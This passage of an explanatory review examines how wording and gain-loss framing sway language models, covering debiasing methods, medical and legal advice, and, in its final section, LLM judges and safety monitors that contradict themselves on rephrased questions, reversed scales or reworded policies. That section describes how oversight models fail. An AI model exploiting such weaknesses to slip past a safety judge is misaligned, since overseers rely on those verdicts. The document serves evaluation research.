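Most of the new details on the cards counted against the gamble. It was slower or less certain, had more side effects, and would affect more people or land if it failed. Only the benefits card gave a reason to take it. When allowed three or four cards, the models read the worst-case card in at least 90% of runs.

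Such details can shrink the gap without making a model less sensitive to the frame. Suppose the odds of a safe choice are eight times as high under gains as under losses. A model that takes the safe option 50% of the time under losses then takes it 89% of the time under gains, a gap of 39 points. If added reasons to choose the safe option raise its share under losses to 92%, the same eightfold effect raises its share under gains to 99%, a gap of only 7 points.

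Gemini's results are similar. Its gap fell from 27 points to 7, but in the researchers' regression, which covers all the versions, the loss frame changed the odds about eightfold both without cards and with four. The regression found a significant framing effect in every model at every card limit, except for Qwen3 with two cards.

When the number of cards rose from two to four, GPT-4o-mini's share of safe choices under the loss frame fell from 60% to 34%, although most of the extra details favored the safe option. A push toward safety can't explain this drop. The extra details made the model's choices depend more on the frame, and the study doesn't show why.

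The prompt format is another confound. The model answered immediately when there were no cards, but when there were cards it first chose what to read and then answered in a second turn. The extra turn could account for some of the drop between no cards and two. The format is the same for two cards and four, and between those the gap shrank by 7 to 13 points in four models but grew by 8 in Qwen3 and 30 in GPT-4o-mini.

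The cards also showed models both frames, because the benefits card described what each option would save and the worst-case card described what each would lose. A fairer experiment would balance the reasons for and against the gamble, use only one frame on the cards, and include a two-turn condition in which the cards contain nothing useful.

A disease outbreak scenario produced nearly all of the remaining gap in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. When the models had read cards and the prompt said that 400 people would die for certain, GPT-4.1 took the safe option in 73% of runs and GPT-4o in 66%. In every other scenario with cards, both took it at least 96% of the time. Without the outbreak scenario, their gaps with cards were 3 points or less. The outbreak resembles the famous disease problem, so the models may have been repeating a familiar pattern or responding to the mention of death.

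The 198 students chose how many cards to open. When they opened none or one, they took the safe option in 69% of gain scenarios and 49% of loss scenarios. When they opened more, the two rates did not clearly differ. Students who open more cards may be more careful anyway, so this doesn't show that information helped. They also opened fewer cards in the loss scenarios, which always came last.

### Asking the model to be objective

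The simplest remedy is to add an instruction to the prompt, but there is little evidence that it works. When Hwang and colleagues told their three models to evaluate the options objectively, the overall flip rate rose from 29% to 51% in Llama, from 22% to 52% in Mistral and from 32% to 53% in Qwen. Asking for a rationale before the decision also raised the rate. Hwang and colleagues conclude that such prompts amplify framing effects.

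Another explanation is that the prompts made the answers erratic. Random choices between two options would differ half the time, and the flip rates under the objectivity instruction were close to 50% for all three kinds of frame. These included vivid wording, which without the instruction had changed answers no more often than a paraphrase did. Testing the same instruction on plain paraphrases would show whether the flips had anything to do with framing.

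The prompts in *CogBias* gave mixed results. Telling models that the order of the options doesn't indicate their quality raised a score for position independence by 40.5%. But similar prompts lowered accuracy by 4.4% on judgment problems such as anchoring. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend prompts only for some biases. An instruction seems to work best when it names a specific feature that the model can ignore, such as the order of a list.

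### Writing out the opposite description

Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DeFrame*, make the model consider the other frame before it settles on an answer. Their procedure uses four calls to the model:

1. The model answers the question.
2. It decides whether the wording is positive or negative, and rewrites the question the other way.
3. It compares the two versions and writes a short guideline for answering both fairly.
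4. It revises its first answer to follow the guideline.

The researchers tested DeFrame on social stereotypes, with eight models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. In one test, BBQ, the model reads a short scenario about people from two groups and answers a question about which of them fits a description. The researchers compared the amount of stereotyping when the question was negative with the amount when it was positive or neutral. DeFrame reduced this difference by 92% on average, and overall stereotyping by 93%.

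That is a large improvement in fairness but weak evidence that the models resist framing effects. The scenarios omitted, by design, the information needed to answer, so "Unknown" was always correct. A model that answered "Unknown" every time would score zero on both measures. DeFrame may have worked by making models give that answer more often. It is the right answer to these questions, but a choice between a sure option and a gamble has no equivalent.

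A test of harmful replies had similar results. Without DeFrame, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful replies to 6.3% of positively worded prompts and 3.2% of negatively worded ones. The reported results imply that with DeFrame the rates were 2.6% and 0.9%. The difference between the two rates roughly halved because harmful replies became rarer, but the ratio rose from two to nearly three. So few replies were harmful that the change in the ratio could be due to chance.

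Rewriting the question helped in some cases. For stereotypes about disability, the difference between Llama's answers to positive and negative questions was 12.3 points at first. It fell to 3.4 points when the model wrote a guideline and revised its answer without seeing the opposite question, and to 0.2 points with the full procedure, which included the opposite question. For stereotypes about gender and race, showing the model the opposite question made almost no further difference.

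### Showing people both frames

For people, seeing both descriptions seems to help more than a hint to think of another one. The hint made no difference to the philosophers, whereas complete descriptions more than halved the gap in DeKay's study. Complete descriptions made people depend less on the frame and didn't just push them toward the sure option. With standard descriptions, the odds of choosing that option were 2.9 times as high under the gain frame as under the loss frame, compared with 1.6 times as high with complete ones.

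But the two studies used different people and problems, and seeing both descriptions often doesn't remove the framing effect. One frame can still dominate, as it did with the Geneva doctors and the beef ratings, and many people keep their inconsistent answers.

A model that follows the DeFrame procedure has an advantage over a philosopher given a hint, because it has to write out the opposite description before it answers. People might also benefit from writing it out. Researchers could easily test this by asking some people to rewrite the disease problem in the other frame and showing others both versions.

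### Changing the hidden state

Developers with access to a model's internal workings can try to remove the frame directly. Hwang and colleagues' method for this, VALIGN (short for value alignment), changes the model's hidden state in three steps each time the model answers. It doesn't train the model.

First, a standing instruction tells the model to step back from the presentation and rely on its core values. Second, the method adds a direction to the hidden state that the researchers obtained by asking the model what values guide its decisions. Third, it removes four directions along which changes in time frame and vividness usually move the hidden state. If h is the hidden state and v is a direction of length 1, removing v gives

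h′ = h − (h · v)v.

If the hidden state were just two numbers and the frame changed only the first, one frame might produce (3, 4) and another (5, 4). This step would turn both into (0, 4), so the decision could no longer depend on the frame.

| Model | Flip rate before | Flip rate with VALIGN |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.6% | 13.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.9% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.3% | 21.1% |

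Removing directions is meant to eliminate dependence on wording, and tests on Llama suggest that this step matters for time frames. Without it, their flip rate was 46%, compared with 13% for the full method. The step made no useful difference for value frames, where the added value direction mattered more. The flip rate can also fall if the method makes a model favor one option more strongly, so researchers should measure the strength of that preference as well as the flip rate.

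Huang and colleagues tried a similar intervention, subtracting a learned "bias direction" from the hidden states of two models with about 70 billion parameters. This reduced biased answers by 26% to 32%, but the learned directions worked only 1.6% better than random ones. Changing the hidden state in almost any direction seems to have weakened the biases, so the result is weak evidence of where the models represent them. The setting that most reduced Qwen's judgment biases also lowered its scores on other tasks by 19 points on average.

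Companies that rent a commercial model usually can't alter its hidden state, so for now these methods mostly suit open models.

### Training on pairs of descriptions

A developer could instead train a model to give the same answer to both descriptions of a choice. There seems to be no published test of this for gain and loss frames. The basic idea is to show the model matched pairs and penalize it by

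(p − q)²,

where p is its probability of choosing the sure option under the gain frame and q is the same probability under the loss frame.

This penalty doesn't specify what the shared answer should be. A model can avoid it by always taking the sure option, which would make it more cautious. Training might also bring p and q to a midpoint, for example from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.5 each. The framing gap would then be zero, but two runs of the same prompt would disagree half the time, up from 32%.

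The training data would therefore need some problems where the sure option is clearly better and some where the gamble is, so that a model with a fixed preference would get some of them wrong. Developers would also have to leave out pairs whose facts differ, or the model would learn to ignore real information. And they would need to test the model on topics and wordings that were not in the training data, since it could learn only that "200 saved" and "400 die" go together.

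The results of swapping the instruction data don't show that such training would fail, because neither dataset was meant to make answers consistent. The original T5's higher score also suggests that enough tuning can change the framing effect considerably.

Canonicalization can remove the framing effect without any training by converting both descriptions into exactly the same text. A model of any size then has no difference in framing to respond to. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang and colleagues reduced the effect by standardizing how prompts stated probabilities. A simple program can put "10% die" next to every "90% survive", but a long medical history or witness statement is harder to standardize. A person or a model has to rewrite it, and the original wording may influence the result.

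## In medicine and law, are models steadier than the professionals?

No published study seems to have given current models and practicing doctors or judges the same cases in both gain and loss frames. Researchers have tested models alone or compared them with professionals' results from earlier experiments. This evidence doesn't show that models are steadier. An older model did worse than physicians on a classic medical problem, and newer ones still change their advice on health, money and legal rights when the wording changes. In two experiments based on court cases, several models followed the law more consistently than judges, but those experiments didn't test framing.

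### Advice on health, money, careers and legal rights

*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* is the most detailed test of gain and loss wording in this kind of advice. Zhang and colleagues used 240 scenarios, 60 each on health, finance, education and careers, and legal and consumer rights. In each scenario, a user asks for advice about a step with an uncertain result, such as investing in a friend's startup or settling a dispute at work. The researchers wrote versions of each scenario with a 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% chance of success, and described each chance in a gain frame, a loss frame and a more neutral wording, for a total of 2,880 prompts (240 × 4 × 3).

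One user, for example, is considering a treatment that a doctor recommended for a chronic condition. When the chance of success is 60%, the prompts mention:

- Gain frame: "a 60% chance that it will lead to a positive health outcome"
- Loss frame: "a 40% chance that it will not lead to a positive health outcome"

Seven models read each prompt in a separate conversation and answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain". Their recommendations differed between the gain and loss frames in 32.4% of the matched sets, but switched between yes and no in only 0.63%.

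The other changes all involved "uncertain". In 60% of all the changes, the model went from "uncertain" under the gain frame to "no" under the loss frame, and in another 32% it went from "yes" to "uncertain", so the loss frame usually made the models less favorable to the step. This test is closer to attribute framing than to the disease problem, because each prompt describes only one option.

Changes like these can matter even though full reversals are rare. A patient who hears "uncertain" about a treatment will probably go back to the doctor with questions, while one who hears "no" may refuse the treatment.

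The models also rated the same step 0.29 points riskier, on a five-point scale, under the loss frame. The difference was 0.54 points when the chance of success was 20% and 0.11 when it was 80%. Three people who read 140 pairs of answers, without knowing which frame had produced which answer, also thought the loss-frame answers made the step sound riskier.

| Model | Recommendation changed | Switched between yes and no |
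|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% | 1.98% |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 1.47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.21% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% | 0.21% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 0.11% |

GPT-4o-mini raises the average a lot. Without it, the other six models changed their recommendations about 27% of the time.

The ranking gives little support to the idea that more capable models are steadier. GPT-5 is much stronger than GPT-4.1-mini but changed its advice slightly more often. The 4-point difference is about as large as its margin of error, so it could be chance. But GPT-5 also switched between yes and no about 14 times, compared with twice for GPT-4.1-mini.

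The models' ranking isn't stable either. Zhang and colleagues rewrote 32 of the scenarios in a conversational style and gave them to three of the models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its advice 32% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 14%, although Claude had been the steadier of the two in the main test.

### How much of this is due to the frame?

The smaller test also gave each model every prompt three times to measure how much its answers varied. Two answers to the same prompt differed in 7.1% of comparisons, while an answer to the gain frame and one to the loss frame differed in 34.3%. Random variation therefore explains only a small part of the difference between frames. The researchers kept this variation low by setting the temperature to 0, so people using ordinary chatbots would probably see more of it.

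Zhang and colleagues don't report how often a paraphrase within the same frame changed an individual recommendation, so some of the 34.3% could reflect a general sensitivity to wording. But a general sensitivity should move advice in both directions, and in the main test 92% of the changes went against the step under the loss frame.

Some of the changes may not have been mistakes. The prompt about the chronic condition doesn't say what will happen without the treatment, and a user who mentions the chance of failure may be hinting at doubts. The models had to choose from three answers, so they couldn't ask about either. The results show that the wording affects advice, but not how often the advice was wrong.

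The study also can't show whether medical advice is steadier than legal advice, because it gives results by model and by probability but not by subject.

### What canonicalization achieved

Zhang and colleagues then replaced the gain and loss sentences with one standard sentence. For a 60% chance of success, the sentence began "The probability that it will lead to a positive outcome is 60%" and then gave the 40% chance that it would not. The three models' rate of changed recommendations fell from 34.2% to 6.7%.

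This result was almost guaranteed because the two versions had become the same prompt. The remaining 6.7% is close to the 7.1% the researchers had already found by repeating a prompt.

Converting a real user's question into the standard form is harder. In the experiment, each prompt had a marked place for the probability, and the researchers knew what belonged there. A working system would have to find the probability in whatever the user typed and recognize what it referred to. If it mistook a 40% chance of side effects for a 40% chance of failure, it would give the model the wrong probability of failure.

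The standard sentence is also a choice of wording. It mentions success first, and a model might give different advice if failure came first. Canonicalization makes the advice consistent, but doctors or lawyers would still have to judge whether it is good.

The researchers also instructed the models to work out both probabilities and to ignore whether the prompt stated them positively or negatively. This reduced the rate of changed recommendations to 22.8%, but it helped less than rewriting the sentence did.

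### GPT-4 and the lung cancer problem

The best-known comparison between models and doctors is now mainly of historical interest. In *Cognitive biases and artificial intelligence*, Wang and Redelmeier (2024) used short clinical cases to test OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro for ten biases. They told the models to answer as 500 different clinicians, who varied in specialty, experience, gender and place of practice.

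The framing case was a version of the lung cancer problem. Petrova (2025), in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*, reports that GPT-4 recommended surgery in 75% of its answers when the case gave survival figures and in 12% when it gave mortality figures. That 63-point gap is larger than the 34-point gap among the physicians tested by McNeil and colleagues in 1982. GPT-4's odds of recommending surgery were 22 times as high with the survival figures as with the mortality figures, while the physicians' odds of choosing it were about five times as high.

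However, the physicians chose for themselves as imagined patients, whereas GPT-4 gave advice in the role of a clinician and answered in its own words. GPT-4 also wrote the answers for all 500 clinicians, and their characteristics made no significant difference to its biases, so the experiment is closer to 500 runs of one model on one problem than to a survey of 500 doctors.

GPT-4's training data probably also included writing about this 40-year-old problem, and the model may have repeated the answers people are known to give, as gpt-oss-120B seemed to do when the prompt named the disease problem.

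Gemini showed no framing effect on the lung cancer case. This is weak evidence of general resistance, because it comes from a single problem, and on some other cases Gemini was biased in the opposite direction from people.

GPT-4 did much better than doctors usually do on a question about screening. It correctly worked out the chance that a patient with a given test result had the disease about 94% of the time, whether the disease was common or rare. Doctors often ignore how common the disease is. GPT-4's performance fits the results on reasoning models, which resist bias best when the answer can be calculated.

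Warning an OpenAI model about cognitive biases didn't help much. In *Forewarning Artificial Intelligence about Cognitive Biases* (Wang and Redelmeier, 2025), the researchers added a sentence asking the model to keep such biases in mind. Its answers became 50% longer and mentioned cognitive biases more than 100 times as often, but overall bias fell by only 6.9%. A doctor might trust such an answer more because it discussed bias, even though it was nearly as biased as before.

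### Patients' questions and mental health conversations

A newer test suggests that the wording of a question can still affect a model's answer when the model has evidence from clinical trials. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, gave eight models summaries of trials of a treatment, then asked about the treatment in positive or negative terms. One pair of questions was "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?", where X was a treatment and Y a condition. Another model classified the effect reported in each answer as an increase in the relevant outcome, a decrease, no difference or uncertain.

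The models' answers agreed 76.2% of the time when they answered the same positive question twice, and 72.0% of the time when they answered a positive and a negative question. All eight models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two models built for medicine, were less consistent across the two kinds of question.

The 4-point difference is much smaller than the 27 points between the two rates in Zhang and colleagues' repeated test, partly because the extra disagreement grows with the square of the framing gap. With two possible answers, an extra 4.2 points corresponds to a typical gap of about 20 percentage points, and an extra 27 points to a gap of about 52. The 20-point estimate is rough because Yun and colleagues repeated only the positive questions to measure random variation.

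Many of their question pairs aren't equivalent descriptions. In one version, a friend says the treatment worked, and in the other, a friend says it didn't. A model could reasonably respond to these differently, but its account of what the trials found should have stayed the same, because a friend's experience can't change those findings.

In longer conversations, the difference in agreement grew to about 8 points after the user had repeated one view several times and announced a decision to take or avoid the treatment. This larger difference therefore measures how easily pressure affects a model's answers, as well as how wording does.

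The researchers expected plain language to make the problem worse, since patients with little medical knowledge ask vaguer questions. They found no detectable difference between plain and technical questions, but the models read the same trials in both cases. There could still be a difference in practice, because a system that searches for its own evidence might find different trials for "womb cancer" than for "uterine carcinosarcoma".

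Bedoui, Greene and Cherkaoui (2026), in *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions*, tested something less closely related to framing. They rewrote each of 653 ambiguous messages from imagined users in distress for five contexts, such as formal record-keeping, legal liability and a supportive advisory role, and recorded whether small open models inferred more than the user had written.

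The record-keeping context had the largest effect, making the odds of such a reply about six times as high as with the basic wording. The actual rates are uncertain because the paper's figures conflict. For the largest Gemma model, the main text gives a rate of 63%, while the appendix gives 96%, up from 35% with the basic wording. The main text may have reported the increase as a rate, since 63 is close to the appendix's 61-point increase.

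Asking for a note for a medical record is different from asking for support, and a therapist would also answer the two requests differently, so these results don't show a failure of invariance. The audit does show that small models may start to speculate about a person's mental state when a request sounds official, which is a risk for clinics that use them to write notes.

None of these newer studies tested doctors or therapists. In earlier experiments, doctors' framing gaps ranged from nothing detectable to 34 points, but the doctors couldn't answer "uncertain" as the models often did. A hospital therefore has no good reason to expect steadier advice from a model than from its doctors, though it does have good reason to include both survival and mortality figures in every prompt. None of the tests included the strongest models now available, which could be better or worse.

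### Cases first given to judges

Researchers have given models at least two cases first used to test judges. In *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026), GPT-4o decided an appeal by a military leader convicted of helping an army that committed war crimes. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had earlier given the case to 31 American federal judges. In one version, the defendant regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation. In the other, he showed no remorse and mocked the court. An earlier ruling supported the conviction half the time and opposed it the other half.

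The judges were about 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the conviction of the unsympathetic defendant, though the defendant's character should not have mattered to the legal question. Character had no detectable effect on GPT-4o or on a group of law students. GPT-4o and the judges differed most when the defendant was sympathetic and the earlier ruling supported the conviction. GPT-4o upheld it in all 25 runs, while 40% of the judges did. The sizes of these effects are very uncertain because the 31 judges were spread over four versions.

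GPT-4o didn't read quite the same materials. The trial judgment and the earlier ruling were too long for it, so it worked from its own summaries of them. It did read the full statement of facts and both sides' arguments, which contained all the details about the defendant's character.

A follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), used a more ordinary case that 61 federal judges had decided. A woman was badly hurt in a car her friend was driving. The judge had to choose between Kansas law, which capped part of her compensation at $250,000, and Nebraska law, which allowed the full $750,000. In some versions the court sat in Wyoming, which applies the law of the state where the accident happened. In others it sat in South Dakota, which applies the law of the state most closely connected to the case, usually the one where both people lived.

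| Who decided | Followed the expected law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

This time the more sympathetic party had no detectable advantage with either the judges or the models. The judges seem to have preferred Nebraska law because they disliked the cap, perhaps thinking it unfair to a badly injured woman. Posner and Saran also doubt that South Dakota's approach allows only one answer, so some judges may have been using discretion the law gave them, and the 52% probably makes the judges look worse than they were.

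GPT-4.1's score shows that a model can be consistent and still often wrong. It always applied the law of the state where both people lived, which is the expected answer in South Dakota but the wrong one in Wyoming. It was therefore right in exactly half of its decisions.

### Framing in legal decisions

Neither experiment tested framing invariance, because remorse and reconciliation are facts about a defendant, even if the law tells judges to ignore them. A model can ignore such facts and still decide differently when a bankruptcy plan states the amount left unpaid instead of the amount paid.

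No published study seems to have tested models on the vaccine or bankruptcy cases, where equivalent descriptions moved judges by 17 to 18.5 points. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI and judicial decisions, lists framing among the biases of human judges that could serve as a baseline for evaluating AI tools. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) notes that researchers have barely explored cognitive biases in models applied to court cases. It tests two biases other than framing, which concern sympathy for victims and deference to prestige. The closest evidence on framing comes from Zhang and colleagues' 60 scenarios about legal and consumer rights, but in those a user asks for advice before acting, and nobody has to rule on a dispute.

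A sentencing task in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* allows a rough comparison on anchoring. In an earlier experiment, legal professionals gave a shoplifter an average of 5.28 months after a pair of dice totaled 3 and 7.81 months after they totaled 9. When the decision model Jev read about the same dice totals before a similar case, its average sentence was only 0.3 months longer after the 9 than after the 3.

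Jev may have seemed to resist the dice only because it was undecided. It could choose any sentence from three to nine months, and it spread its probability so widely that its average stayed near the middle. Its reported confidence never averaged more than 18% for any dice total.

Random variation may also be a larger problem in law than the results for GPT-5 suggest. Posner and Saran describe a study by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme in which models older than GPT-5 decided which side should win a legal dispute. Some gave inconsistent answers on up to half of the questions when the researchers repeated the same prompt, even at temperature 0.

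Current evidence supports using a strong model to check whether a draft ruling applies a clear legal rule correctly, but it doesn't support the claim that the model would be steadier than a judge when lawyers describe the same settlement as a gain or a loss.

### What a fair comparison would need

For a direct comparison, professionals and models would have to answer the same questions, in the same role, with the same possible answers. Doctors who imagine being patients are in a different role from a model that advises as a doctor. If only the models can answer "uncertain", they can change their advice in ways that the doctors can't.

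The cases should be new, as Jev's results show. It answered a famous probability question correctly in all 500 responses and an edited version incorrectly in all 500. Both versions had one statement giving a person's job and another giving the same job plus membership of an activist group. The first statement is always at least as likely to be true.

Posner and Saran checked whether GPT-5 already knew their car accident case by asking it to name the source. It couldn't, and it sometimes wrongly credited the law professor Cass Sunstein. This is some evidence that the case was new to it, but a model can learn from a text without being able to name it. Unpublished cases are safer, and doctors and judges won't recognize them from university either.

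Each case should be written in both frames. A model can answer both versions, but a doctor would remember the first, so each doctor should see only one version of a case, assigned at random, with half of the doctors reading each frame. Suppose 100 doctors each answer 16 cases from a set of 40, eight in each frame. This gives 800 answers per frame and a margin of error of about 5 percentage points on the average difference between frames. The true margin would be somewhat wider, because answers from the same doctor or about the same case tend to be similar.

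Researchers also have to compare variation across people with variation across runs of a model. If 70% of doctors recommend surgery, perhaps 70 of every 100 would always recommend it and the other 30 never would. But if a model recommends surgery in 70% of runs, one system is giving different answers to the same question. Posner and Saran accept that repeated runs are more like asking one person many times than asking many people.

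Running a model more times on the same case therefore can't replace testing it on more cases, and GPT-5's 200 decisions were all about versions of one car accident. At a temperature of 0, a model also gives nearly the same answer every time, so its framing gap on a single case will usually be close to zero or 100 points. A group of doctors who disagree will usually have a gap somewhere in between. Researchers can compare the two gaps only by averaging over many cases.

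To compare how often advice changes, researchers would also need to know how often doctors change their answers when the framing stays the same. Some doctors could answer the same case again, in the same words, several weeks later, which would be the human equivalent of repeating a prompt.

Even if doctors and a model had the same average gap, the consequences for patients could differ. If a frame changes the advice of 20% of doctors on every case, a patient who asks for a second opinion will probably reach a doctor it didn't affect. If it changes a model's advice on 20% of cases, every patient with such a case will get the changed advice, and asking the same model again in the same words won't help.

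## Can a model that depends on wording be trusted to check other systems?

Developers often use one language model, known as an LLM judge, to grade or check the output of another. LLM judges score answers in benchmarks, flag harmful posts and decide whether an AI agent has followed a safety policy. Rewording the question changes some of their verdicts, though usually less than a tenth for the strongest judges. They are useful for sorting cases, but a single verdict on one wording isn't enough to settle an important one.

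### Answering "yes" to opposite questions

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, asked 14 judges opposite questions about the same material, such as whether a comment was toxic and whether it was non-toxic. A judge that gives the same answer to both questions contradicts itself. The judges assessed 1,000 items each for truthfulness, toxicity and grammar. They also assessed whether each of 300 responses to prompts seeking forbidden help gave concrete guidance. Like Huang's questions about approving and opposing, these pairs test sensitivity to wording in general, not the effect of framing outcomes as gains or losses.

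The table gives the average share of contradictory pairs across the four tasks, with model sizes in billions of parameters.

| Family | Contradictory pairs |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 1: 66%; 8: 24%; 70: 8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5: 48%; 3: 60%; 7: 17%; 14: 26%; 32: 8%; 72: 7% |
| OpenAI (sizes secret) | GPT-4o: 7.6%; o4-mini: 7.6%; GPT-5-mini: 5.7%; GPT-5: 5.8% |

Tossing a coin would produce contradictory judgments half the time, and the smallest models did about that badly or worse. Larger models did much better, but the improvement leveled off. Qwen2.5 gained only about one point between 32 and 72 billion parameters, and GPT-5 did no better than GPT-5-mini. The poor result for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen comes entirely from toxicity, where it contradicted itself on 71% of comments.

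Random variation doesn't explain the contradictions. When the researchers gave GPT-5-mini identical prompts three times, its answers disagreed at a rate of only 0.8%.

The direction of the errors differed between model families. The reported figures imply that about four-fifths of Llama 3.3's contradictions were double "yes" answers, while about four-fifths of GPT-5's were double "no" answers. Llama will therefore tend to flag too much content when asked "Is this toxic?" and too little when asked "Is this non-toxic?", while GPT-5 will tend to do the reverse.

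If a question has a right answer and a model gives opposite verdicts when the wording changes, exactly one of the two verdicts is wrong. GPT-5 contradicted itself on 10.7% of the responses to forbidden requests, so its average error rate across the two wordings must have been at least 5.3%.

All the prompts told the judges to think step by step, but they still made these errors. In one case, GPT-5 assessed a response about making a video game that glorified violence against civilians. It answered "yes" when asked whether the response gave concrete guidance, pointing to specific design details. It also answered "yes" when asked whether the response avoided concrete guidance, saying the description was too general. Someone who read only one of these explanations would have little reason to doubt it.

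### Reversing a grading scale

Many judges give a score instead of a yes or no. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven judges would give the same grade when 1, rather than 5, meant "excellent". They converted the reversed scores back by subtracting each from 6, then counted exact matches with the ordinary scores. They also ran the ordinary scale twice to measure how often a judge's score changed without the reversal.

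These are the results for three judges that graded summaries of documents:

| Judge | Same scale twice | Ordinary and reversed scales | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 98% match | 81% match | 17 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% match | 82% match | 4 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90% match | 65% match | 25 points |

Gemma and GPT-5.4 each give a different grade in nearly a fifth of cases when the scale is reversed. Most of GPT-5.4's changes also occur when the scale stays the same, while most of Gemma's are due to the reversal. This difference matters to a developer who wants to fix the problem, but it matters less to someone whose work is being graded.

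Size didn't help in the one pair of models from the same family. Qwen3.5 with 122 billion parameters was more sensitive to the reversal than the 27-billion version on four of five benchmarks. But the larger model uses only about 10 billion of its parameters at a time, so it isn't larger in every respect.

### Rewriting a safety policy

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, rewrote the policy that LLM judges use to label records of AI agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Some rewrites changed the sentence structure or vocabulary, others moved the exceptions to the front, and three people confirmed that these rewrites kept the same meaning. The researchers also wrote a strict and a lenient policy, which should produce different verdicts.

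| Judge | Verdicts that changed with no rewording | Additional changes from equivalent rewording | Verdicts that changed from strict to lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1 points | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6 points | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5 points | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6 points | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8 points | 59.0% |

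Moving the exceptions had the largest effect on DeepSeek (+9.1 points) and Claude (+6.4). Changing the actual standard had a far larger effect on every judge than the meaningless changes did, and almost all the verdicts that changed went from unsafe to safe, as they should. Weng and colleagues' own figures therefore contradict their claim that the judges responded to meaningful and meaningless changes with "comparable strength".

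GPT-5.6 Sol, the only large frontier model in the group, showed no detectable effect of equivalent rewording. This is encouraging evidence that scale helps, although it comes from one model and 200 cases. The researchers still call Sol "fragile" because 31% of its changed verdicts involved clear cases and equivalent policies. Random changes would produce a share of about 30%, since half of the relevant cases were clear and three of the five rewrites were equivalent. Sol's verdicts therefore seem to vary at random rather than in response to wording.

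A judge that is steady when one policy is reworded may not be steady with another. Among the four smaller judges, GPT-5.4-mini was the least affected by rewording the main policy, but the most affected when the researchers repeated the test with a different policy.

### Content moderation

Small models can be much less reliable as moderators. *Safety-Flag* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 97% of the harmless items in one benchmark, and 49% after the policy was paraphrased.

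Even the letters that stand for the answers can change a model's judgments. On an ethics benchmark, OLMo 2 7B missed 80% of the items it should have flagged and wrongly flagged 3% of the rest. When the researchers switched which letter meant "flag" and which meant "do not flag", it missed 2% but wrongly flagged 73%. A company that tested only one version would have misjudged whether its moderator was too strict or too lenient.

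*Case as Judge* (2026) proposes a way to avoid this dependence on the policy's wording. The system compares a new post with labeled past cases, and each sufficiently similar case counts as a vote for its label. No language model reads the policy during the decision. However, somebody still has to apply the policy when labeling the cases, so any labeling mistakes will affect later decisions.

### When a steady judge ignores the question

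A judge that ignores its instructions will give the same verdict however they are worded. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested a judge by reversing the meaning of the grading criterion for health conversations, which should have reversed every verdict. The judge changed its verdict for only 16.8% of responses from one model and 32.2% of those from another.

A paraphrase test would give this judge too much credit for consistency. Asking opposite questions is a better test because the correct answer has to change. Weng and colleagues' strict and lenient policies serve a similar purpose, since a judge that ignored the policy would give the same verdicts under both.

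### When a model writes what the supervisor reads

Human review is the usual safeguard against a bad verdict, but the reviewer often reads a model's summary instead of the original material. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) found that model-written summaries changed the sentiment of their source in 26.42% of cases.

Most of these changes were fairly mild. In an earlier version of the study, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, GPT-4o-mini classified 1,000 product reviews, 1,000 news interviews and their summaries as positive, neutral or negative. At most 4% of any model's review summaries and less than 1% of its interview summaries completely reversed the sentiment of the original. Models more often turned a negative interview or a positive review into a neutral summary.

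A change of sentiment isn't always a distortion. In one example, a customer praised a tablet at length and then returned it because of its storage, battery and speakers. The classifier labeled the review neutral and the summary negative. The summary seems fair, since the customer ended up disappointed.

Even so, summaries can have a large effect on readers. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes a test in which 70 people read either original reviews or model-written summaries. People said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after a summary and 52% after an original. The university calls this "32% more likely", but the difference is 32 percentage points, a relative increase of 62%. The researchers chose summaries with extreme changes, so a typical summary would have a smaller effect. Summaries also leave out facts, so this isn't a pure framing effect.

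The direction of a model's slant depends on the material, so supervisors can't simply correct for it. Models often toned down positive product reviews, but *Soft Deception by Design*, a presentation on the US Federal Trade Commission's website, reports that AI summaries of hotel reviews were more positive than the reviews, especially for poorly rated hotels. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) tested 27 models on news and found that their summaries often contained more framing, meaning selective emphasis and omission, than human-written ones. Framing was particularly common in summaries about science and public health.

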